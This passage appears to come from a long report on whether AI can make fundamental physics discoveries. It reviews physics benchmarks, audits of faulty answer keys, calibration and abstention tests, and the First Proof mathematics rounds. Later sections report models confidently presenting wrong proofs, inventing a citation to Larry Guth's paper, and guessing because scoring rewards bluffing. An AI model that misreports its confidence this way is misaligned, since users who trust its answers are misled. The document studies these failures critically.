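| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | Predictions of protein structures and weather |
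| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | A mathematical framework or guiding principle | Calculus, general relativity | None as of July 2026 |

The categories can overlap. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of Einstein's equations belongs in Category A, but it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood general relativity as a whole.

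The paper also describes AI as moving in the opposite direction from astronomy and physics. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler found equations, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which equations follow. Early AI programs such as BACON looked for explicit equations, whereas some of the most celebrated recent systems, including AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions without producing a law. Shalyt and colleagues compare them to Mayan astronomy. When such a system predicts poorly, engineers retrain it, and there is no crisis of the sort that leads to a new theory because the system has no stated assumptions to reject.

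Shalyt and colleagues attribute this trend to incentives rather than any law of AI development, so it can't show that AI is incapable of finding principles. The trend also describes language models poorly, because they write out formulas and proofs that people can read. The paper lists under Category B formulas for particle scattering that were found with the help of language models.

The lack of AI results in Category C matters, but it is only weak evidence of a permanent limit. If Wolf is right that real paradigm shifts happen only once or twice a year, there is little reason to expect many from systems that only recently began to settle open questions. People may also take decades to recognise a new framework. Mathematicians developed the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it. The paper's own example of a Category C advance in mathematics, a structure that unifies many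 formulas for constants such as π, came from algorithm-assisted research. Whether any AI has reached Category C therefore depends partly on how much of the work a machine must do to get the credit. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim of September 2026 would change the table only if the solution introduced a new framework.

### The pull towards consensus

Shalyt and colleagues think the scarce skill is judging which ideas are worth pursuing, since a wide enough search will produce plenty of new ones. Physicists who have this scientific taste rarely write down how they make such judgments, so models have little to learn it from. They argue that training makes this worse by rewarding answers that sound sensible to the mainstream of a field. Models learn to "notice when the field disagrees and update toward the center", even though a breakthrough looks wrong to the mainstream until it succeeds.

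This argument is only partly right about training. In the first stage, a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies, so this stage preserves minority opinions in proportion to how often they appear. If one text in a thousand continues a sentence with an unorthodox claim, the best probability for that claim is 0.001. The tendency towards conventional answers comes mostly from the later stage, in which people rate the replies, and from the habit of asking for only one answer. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of proposing some unorthodox idea, 50,000 independent attempts would almost certainly produce it. If the chance were one in a million billion, no practical number of attempts would be enough. Nobody knows which figure is closer for an idea like the equivalence principle.

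Even if the system produced the idea, it would still have to pick it out of the other 49,999 answers. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, sees this as the weak point of automated research systems, which judge their own ideas by simulated peer review and agreement with established results. A truly new way of seeing a problem would score badly on both. He also cites a study of 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI published more but collectively covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Those scientists may have chosen problems with plenty of data, so the study is better evidence of how people use AI than of what ideas AI can produce.

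### Search, rewards and recombination

AlphaGo's move 37 is the standard example of a machine departing from human opinion. The program first learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it explored possible continuations and estimated its chance of winning from each. DeepMind later said the program had put the probability of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, but chose it because its search found that the move led to good positions. Training partly by imitation had not limited the program to moves that people were likely to play. Its evaluations were not perfect, however, and it lost the fourth game after Lee Sedol played an equally improbable move.

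Reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to language models. The model tries the same problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depends on the result, not on whether the reasoning resembles anything people have written. In one common version, the weight given to an attempt is (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare success common, but the model has to succeed at least once first, and it may need to train on easier problems to do so.

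It also needs a way to check whether an answer is right. Djajadikerta points out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, could teach itself chess because the rules determine who has won. Science has no comparable rule for determining which theory is right. Physicists could not at first decide between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's by experiment, and simplicity is not a safe guide either. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, in which electrons sit in a ball of positive charge, was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but it was wrong.

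The optimists have a strong case where results can be checked. Shalyt and colleagues accept that AI creativity seems to have no fundamental limit. Besides move 37, they cite the AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which combined techniques from two fields, and an AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. These cases count against LeCun's description of language models as retrieval systems. They don't show whether a model can choose a good physical principle, a choice that no computer can quickly verify.

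Optimists can also point out that human discoveries recombine existing ideas. Djajadikerta notes that Darwin took gradual change from Charles Lyell's geology and competition for resources from Thomas Malthus's economics. Einstein combined the old fact that everything falls at the same rate with a geometry he learned from Grossmann. A machine that has read everything could try combinations that no individual would think of. But a list of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three, so the limiting factor is again judgement about which ones to pursue.

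Sceptics reply that the necessary concept may not be on the list. Djajadikerta's example is William Farr, who found that deaths from cholera in Victorian London fell with height above the Thames and took this as evidence that bad air caused the disease. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak but not discovered a waterborne germ, since nobody had recorded one. However, a language model could also have been trained on John Snow's 1849 pamphlet, which argued that cholera spread through water, although most doctors did not believe it.

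Optimists should also say what would prove them wrong. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, complains that they respond to every shortcoming with "not yet", which no evidence can refute. They could instead predict that systems with more computing power and better checkers will come closer to passing a clean Einstein test. If systems kept improving at checkable problems but got no closer to rediscovering relativity, that would be evidence that search and rewards are not enough.

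### Proposed remedies

Shalyt and colleagues want to give AI systems a sandbox for building theories. A language model would propose a symmetry or an equation, and computer-algebra programs would check whether it was consistent before anyone compared it with data. Physicists already have much of the software. The paper also describes unpublished work by one of its authors that starts from a known theory of low-energy physics and searches for deeper theories that reduce to it.

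A more ambitious proposal is to build an AI that treats axioms as provisional. A theorem prover such as Lean checks that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms. The proposed system would instead adopt some axioms, derive their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever it found a contradiction or a conflict with the data.

Checking the theory in a formal system might have saved Einstein two years. By 1913 he and Grossmann had come very close to the right equations but discarded them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake came from an assumption about static gravitational fields. In a formal system they would have had to state this assumption, and a computer could then have tried doing without it. Even with eight assumptions, there are only 256 subsets to try. But a contradiction doesn't show which assumption is wrong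 or what should replace it. Nor could a consistency checker have been used to choose between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, since both would have passed.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest training systems to hold on to unpopular ideas for a long time, as Einstein did, to counter the pull of consensus. But Einstein's persistence also led him to defend his incorrect 1913 theory for two years. A useful system would need a way to determine when to abandon an idea, which is again a problem of judgement.

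Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that learns to simulate how scenes develop and lets an AI intervene in them, for example by cutting the lift's cable. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which a language model would pause its reasoning, request a short clip of an imagined scene from a video generator, and treat the clip as a hypothesis to examine. In the paper's example, a juggler throws one ball a metre up and another two metres, then carefully climbs a tall ladder, and the model must say where the second ball is in relation to the first. Both balls have landed long before she reaches the top, which is easier to notice if you picture the scene. Training would reward correct final answers and could deduct a little for each clip, so that the model learned to request clips only when they helped. The paper reports no experimental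 results, and Nwadike and colleagues say that the training data for the proposal hardly exist.

A video generator also learns from footage of the familiar world. Zahavy himself warns that it may show an apple falling because apples usually fall in videos. No camera has travelled beside a beam of light. When Einstein imagined doing so at 16, the picture was useful because a frozen wave of light conflicted with the equations of electromagnetism. A model would need to know those equations to notice the conflict. The equivalence principle would pose the opposite difficulty, because modern footage of astronauts floating in orbit would give away much of what Einstein had to imagine.

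## Exams with known answers

Whether training can supply insight is hard to settle by argument, so researchers also give the models exams made up of hard questions with known answers. Marking is quick, and examiners can give every new model the same questions. Scores have risen very fast since 2025, partly because the models improved and partly because physicists found that many answers marked wrong were right.

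### How experts write an exam for a language model

The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Specialists submitted questions, the organisers kept those that leading models got wrong, and other specialists reviewed the remaining ones. Leading models scored below 10% at release, partly because of how the organisers had selected the questions.

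Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 100 submitted questions include five with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 of the 95 sound questions but none of the five faulty ones, because a model's correct answer won't match a wrong key. The faulty share rises from 5% to 21% (5 of 24), leaving reviewers to catch all five.

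Physicists later built a narrower exam called CritPt. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes its 71 research-style challenges, which more than 50 physicists wrote from their own work. A contributor might change a published calculation, apply a known method to a new system, or ask for a step that a paper had skipped, so that the answer wasn't public even though the methods were. The contributors considered a typical challenge comparable to a warm-up exercise for a new graduate student. They also split the challenges into 190 smaller checkpoints, such as solving a simplified version, to see which parts of a project a model could complete.

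Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The coordinators usually went through at least three rounds of revision with its author, and other physicists checked the derivations. Zhu and colleagues published one challenge as an example and kept the answers to the other 70 secret. Developers must submit answers to all 70 at once, and the grading server returns only the total score, so nobody can use it to work out the answers one by one.

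The published example concerns a code that spreads two quantum bits of information over four so that some errors can be detected. Every two-bit operation in a circuit goes wrong with probability *p*, and the model must find how accurately the circuit prepares the intended state once runs with detected errors are discarded. The answer contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in *p*, with coefficients such as 2048/3375, which makes it too complicated to guess, unlike the many results in physics that come out as 0, 1/2 or π. Zhu and colleagues took the idea of using answers that are hard to guess partly from FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems whose hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research.

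The examiners mark only the final result, so they cannot set questions whose answer is an explanation.

### From the first scores to the latest

In September 2025 the best model on CritPt was OpenAI's GPT-5, which averaged 5.7% over five runs on the 70 secret challenges. It reached 10.6% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis with 9.1%, and GPT-5.1 was second with 4.9%, The Decoder reported. Artificial Analysis runs this exam without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools over many steps, so the 9.1% is best compared with GPT-5's 5.7%. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 35.7%.

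Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, averaged 47.3% on the exam's text-only physics questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now uses a refined version of the exam, called HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Of its 1,000 questions, half test reasoning and half test knowledge.

### The Yale re-grading

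Scores this low puzzled physicists who found the models very capable in their own work. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale University (2026) re-examined six physics exams to find out whether the models or the exams were at fault. For four of the exams, they collected the 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had originally been marked wrong. Reviewers found that the question or answer key was faulty in 143 cases, the marking program had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made an error in only 12. For the other two exams, CritPt and a test of condensed matter theory called CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. Across all six exams, they counted 308 errors, of which 19 were the model's.

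Some of the faults are obvious without advanced physics. In a question about a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth resting on top, the model's answer for the tension was *P*/(3√6) and the key had √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the marking program compared their written forms and gave no credit. A question about the apparent angles between stars required the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither can be negative, yet the key had −√2. The model had the correct answer, 2 − √2. Another question gave three options for an electron's time of flight but no distance or speed. The model answered that the information was insufficient and lost the mark because the key had 33 nanoseconds.

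The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Exam | Questions before and after the audit | Average score before | Average score after | Solved at least once in four attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, then 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100, then 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
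| HLE-Physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

Part of the rise comes from deleting questions. In the first four exams in the table, the team removed faulty questions instead of repairing them, and looked for faults only among the questions that the model had failed. In the audited run on HLE-Physics, the model passed 104 of 202 questions. Deleting 86 of the failed ones raised its score from 51% to 90% (104 of 116). The deletions were fair if the questions were faulty, and Ansari and colleagues say that the model had often solved them correctly. But the audit could not catch questions for which the model and the answer key had the same wrong answer.

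The count of 12 also understates the model's mistakes. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and reviewers saw only the questions it failed every time, so the count leaves out any it got right on a later attempt. On a single attempt, it still failed about one in five of the HLE-Physics questions that survived the audit. The reviewers of these four exams, who were physics PhD students, also had a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have biased them towards the model.

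On CritPt, the same model averaged about 32% over five attempts at each of 70 challenges, and 87.5% on a revised set of 54. The team could find suitable experts for only 56 of the original challenges, and those experts repaired 19 and dropped two. The model's 94.4% score on the revised set is the share of challenges it solved at least once in four attempts, so the 87.5% average is the closest match to the 32%.

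These two averages were measured under different conditions. The model averaged 82.6% on the 56 challenges under the Yale team's procedure before any repairs, so badly worded questions explain little of the gap. Artificial Analysis had not let the model use tools, but the Yale team did. The Yale team also had no access to the official answers, so each reviewer worked out a solution, with AI help if they wanted it, and a language model marked the answers. CritPt's own server checks answers with a program, which by default requires exact results to agree to 12 significant digits. The server reports only total scores, so outsiders cannot tell which answers it rejected or why.

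Anthropic reached a similar figure in a separate audit, which Ansari and colleagues cite. After experts corrected 31 problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4%, although Anthropic was testing its own model. CritPt's creators have since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis lets models run code when it tests them on it. The 35.7% score on the original version is a poor measure of how much physics the best models can do.

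When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it often had the right physics. On one question, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. On another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it relied on the correct rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing points don't show where the centre of mass was at any one moment. Feynman wanted researchers to look for facts like this that might invalidate their results.

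### One success or a dependable one

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails four times in a row with probability 0.3^4, or 0.8%, so it succeeds at least once in four attempts 99% of the time. The probability that it succeeds at least four times out of five is only 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5, or about 53%. Both figures are correct, so a developer could describe the model as almost perfect while a user who needs the right answer every time could call it a coin toss.

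Zhu and colleagues used the stricter rule on CritPt, counting a challenge as "consistently solved" if a model got it right in at least four of five runs. GPT-5, with code and web search, averaged 12.6% and consistently solved 10.0%, or seven challenges out of 70. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.0% and consistently solved none. GPT-5's drop is too small to fit The Decoder's description of a collapse across the board. With a 12.6% chance on every challenge, GPT-5 would have met the rule on only about one in 900. The seven challenges account for at least 28 of its roughly 44 correct answers, so it could solve a few challenges almost every time and the others rarely or never.

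GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the corrected CritPt cluster in the same way. It failed 27 of its 216 attempts, and 21 of those failures were on six of the 54 challenges. It failed all four attempts at three of those six. If each attempt had failed independently with a probability of 12.5%, the chance of failing all four attempts at a given challenge would be about 1 in 4,000.

Asking again is therefore a poor way for a user to check an answer. All four attempts at the projectile question contained the same mistake, so someone who compared them would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

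### Forty-nine out of fifty

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), the model got it wrong but did better than he expected, so he and a colleague asked other physicists for more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents the resulting set of 50 problems. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. The organisers asked for the hardest problems contributors could think of, but unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, they didn't reject a problem because a model could solve it.

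One of the problems concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five spacetime dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking particular care at the end points, where the equations break down. Raju, one of the paper's authors, needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models simply reused the five-dimensional formulas.

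GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could run code and search the web. Running the whole set cost about $116 in computing. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Without web search, Astra still solved 46. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the literature.

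The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the expert contributors rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer had been right in every case. Its score before these corrections was close to 90%, unwire.hk reports. One of the flawed solutions came from Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and says it flags something in almost every one.

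Each model took the exam only once. Even if the 50 problems were a random sample of their kind, 49 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. Neither limitation would change the overall result much. A bigger limitation is that contributors had to set problems with definite answers, and the organisers had advised them to publish any important results themselves. Chandra and colleagues describe the remaining problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that a physicist extends a known result by known techniques.

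Raju has told people he won't write another set of problems, because the participants had already contributed the hardest ones they could and AI could now do the hardest well-defined calculations that humans can. The exam supports this claim about AI for calculations that take an expert about a day, but not for those that take a year, because nobody would contribute a problem that long to an exam.

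Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It reversed the direction of the others, in that the solver received a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has slightly imprecise data and must work out the physics behind them, bending some rules along the way. This problem is the closest in the set to abduction. But its wording also involved some play on terms, and the author of such a puzzle knows something that the solver has to guess, so this single failure is weak evidence that models can't do abduction.

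### What the examiner has already done

A physicist reaches a calculation with a definite answer only late in a project. According to Chandra and colleagues, someone must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it, and turn one of those questions into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current models are not adept at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. They admit they could not quantify these impressions. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous, one of the Yale team, similarly expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but says that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing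 and build a model to explain it.

Results fall sharply on problems that nobody has solved, even when the AI doesn't have to come up with the problem itself. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, each with its research context and earlier progress. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, and judges accepted its solutions to 14.0% of the problems. That is a respectable score on problems that specialists had left unsolved, although a judge's approval is weaker evidence than a formal proof. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, but the agents did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

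An exam also can't test for a new principle, because the examiner writes the answer key using existing principles. On an exam based on Lorentz's equations, for instance, a student would get the same marks whether or not they assumed that the ether exists.

It is just as hard to tell from a total score whether a model admits what it doesn't know. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a mark for correctly replying that an electron's time of flight could not be determined. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly called two of the 50 problems impossible and lost those marks too. In all these exams, as in the Einstein test, declining to answer scores no better than a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models are also asked to state their confidence, but their replies don't affect the accuracy score.

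## Tests of whether a model admits what it does not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author and OpenAI researcher, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers call plausible but false statements like these hallucinations.

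Ordinary exams can't show whether a model admits what it doesn't know, because they score a blank the same as a wrong answer. Other tests let the model decline to answer (abstention) or ask how confident it is. Feynman said he could live with not knowing, and these tests check for something similar in a machine, though they can measure only its behaviour.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. To measure this, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

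| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 18.5 percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam uses a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. For this table, the result is 20.8 points.

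When the exam came out in early 2025, its creators reported calibration errors above 70% for all the leading models they tested. The models got most questions wrong while reporting high confidence in their answers. But the way the organisers chose the questions made this look worse than it was. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 100 questions and gets 90 right, which is perfect calibration. If an organiser then removes every question the model answered correctly, it will have 90% confidence and no correct answers on the remaining ten.

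Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the Yale audit. If a model with those scores had claimed 80% confidence on every question, it would have looked overconfident by about 33 points before the audit and about one point after.

A low calibration error isn't enough either. The model in the table got 58 of 100 answers right. If it had stated 58% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but a user couldn't have told which answers to trust. To be useful, confidence has to be higher for the right answers than for the wrong ones.

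### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let it work them out. A model can learn to spell or add from examples, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out the next person's.

The proof uses a text generator to classify a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones. A statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. A model that often misclassifies these statements must also generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate, minus some corrections that are usually small. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate can be estimated from how many appear only once in the training text, which is a guide to how many the text leaves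 out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" never produces a falsehood. It also doesn't cover every mistake. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

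The second stage could teach the model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on exams that reward guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, for example, a random guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while a blank earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a decent answer that contains a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no credit for declining in four other widely used benchmarks.

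Training can create the same incentive. Reinforcement learning makes a lucky guess more likely to be repeated, and it discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, because neither earns a reward. Human raters can add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

### A marking scheme that rewards honesty

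Kalai and colleagues want exams to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore gains from answering only if its chance of being right exceeds the target.

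With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

Some human exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating a confidence target in each question's instructions. They argue that the main benchmarks should adopt this, because a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh dozens that reward bluffing. Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. If the instructions don't specify the penalty for a mistake, a difference in how often two models answer may only reflect different assumptions about that penalty. Testers can also give a model the same questions at several targets and check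 whether it declines more of them as the penalty rises.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, tests commercial products that look things up in documents before answering, without telling them the penalty for wrong answers. The penalty is 4, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The test shows customers how the products behave as sold, but not whether they would be more careful if told the penalty.

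The scheme works only if a model can roughly estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A model that gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering at a confidence target of 75%, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Publishing the rule gives developers a reason to fix this, but doesn't itself make the model's confidence more accurate.

### Tests of factual knowledge

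*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, uses a simpler version of this idea. Models must answer 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, medicine and engineering without looking anything up. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer counts as zero, so answering raises the expected score when a model's confidence is above 50%.

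When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days with a score of 13, because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was more careful. It got just over half of the questions right, but on the rest it declined only about one time in eight and otherwise gave a wrong answer. These models are now several generations old, but Gemini's result shows that a model can lead a test of reliability while still answering most of the questions it should decline.

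SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in September 2025, has 1,000 short factual questions and a more forgiving score. The score is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. A model therefore raises its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at release with 55.6%, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right.

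Which model looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Of the two systems from the start of this report, one answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while the other answers all 100 and gets 80 right.

| Scoring rule | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 60 | 80 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 75 | 80 |
| AA-Omniscience | 60 | 60 |
| Kalai's rule with a 75% target | 60 | 20 |

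Which rule is appropriate depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Questions with something wrong in them

A model can also fail by answering a question that has no proper answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of questions that a careful person would decline or query. These questions have unknown answers, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement or depend on outdated facts. The question about an electron's time of flight would belong with those that leave out information, since it gave no distance or speed.

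AbstentionBench tested 20 leading models in 2025 and found that larger models were little better at declining questions they could not answer. Training models to reason in steps made them 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. This may be because the training rewards correct answers and never rewards declining, but the comparison does not prove it. The models are now old, and developers may have changed how they train newer ones.

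The test is cleaner in mathematics, because testers can make sure that a statement is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) used a language model to alter theorems from advanced competitions so that they looked plausible but were demonstrably false, and an expert checked the results. The testers then asked other models to prove the altered theorems. Another model graded the replies on a four-step scale, from trying to prove the false statement (worst) to disproving it and working out the original theorem (best). GPT-5 performed better than the other models tested, but it still tried to prove the false statement 29% of the time. Models were more likely to do so when they struggled with the original problem.

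This last result is a problem for anyone hoping to use a model on open questions. As questions get harder, the model becomes less likely to detect that something is wrong with them, even though users need it to do so more.

A newer family of tests, BrokenArXiv, takes its theorems from research papers. *Euston* (2026) describes typical alterations, such as weakening an assumption, reversing an inequality or changing a constant by a factor of two. It also points out that if a test contains only false statements, a model could get full marks by calling everything false. If testers pair each false statement with its true original, that strategy scores only 50%.

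### An Olympiad problem and the first round of First Proof

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. It solved every problem except the sixth, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The correct answer is 2,112. A plausible wrong answer is 4,048, the number of tiles needed if the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal.

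OpenAI's researchers reported that the model recognised that it did not have a solution. If so, it avoided a very tempting wrong answer under exam conditions where a wrong guess would have lost no marks. However, the evidence is a single problem, reported by the company that built the model.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) was a better test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already found answers, with proofs of five pages or less, but had never put them online. They released the answers in encrypted form and published the key about a week later, so everyone had time to try the questions first. A model could not have seen the solutions in training, and it had to produce a proof, which is much harder to bluff than a number.

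According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A system with two right and eight wrong would score 20% under ordinary marking. Under the rule with a 75% target, it would score −22 points out of a possible 10, which is lower than the score for a blank page.

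OpenAI also tried the problems with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the final number of correct proofs at about five. Pachocki's forecast was reasonable, but the company's experts helped to make it. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the model itself could tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

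Google DeepMind's entry, Aletheia, is an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it and revises it. If no draft passes the check, it can stop without offering a solution. Most of the expert assessors accepted its solutions to six of the ten problems. Google reports that it returned "no solution found" on some of the others. This is much more useful to mathematicians than a purported proof for all ten, because they spend less time refuting wrong proofs.

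### The later rounds

The February round had no formal marking and let participants run their own systems. In the June 2026 round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, and 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

Problem 4, in geometry, defeated all four systems, so it makes a natural test of admitted ignorance. Three of them relied mainly or entirely on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, and they failed in very different ways:

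- ProofCouncil, a harness in which AI critics review an AI author's drafts, made some real progress and said very clearly that it had not proved the main result.
- A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, proved a different and weaker theorem.
- GPT-5.5 Pro on its own quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

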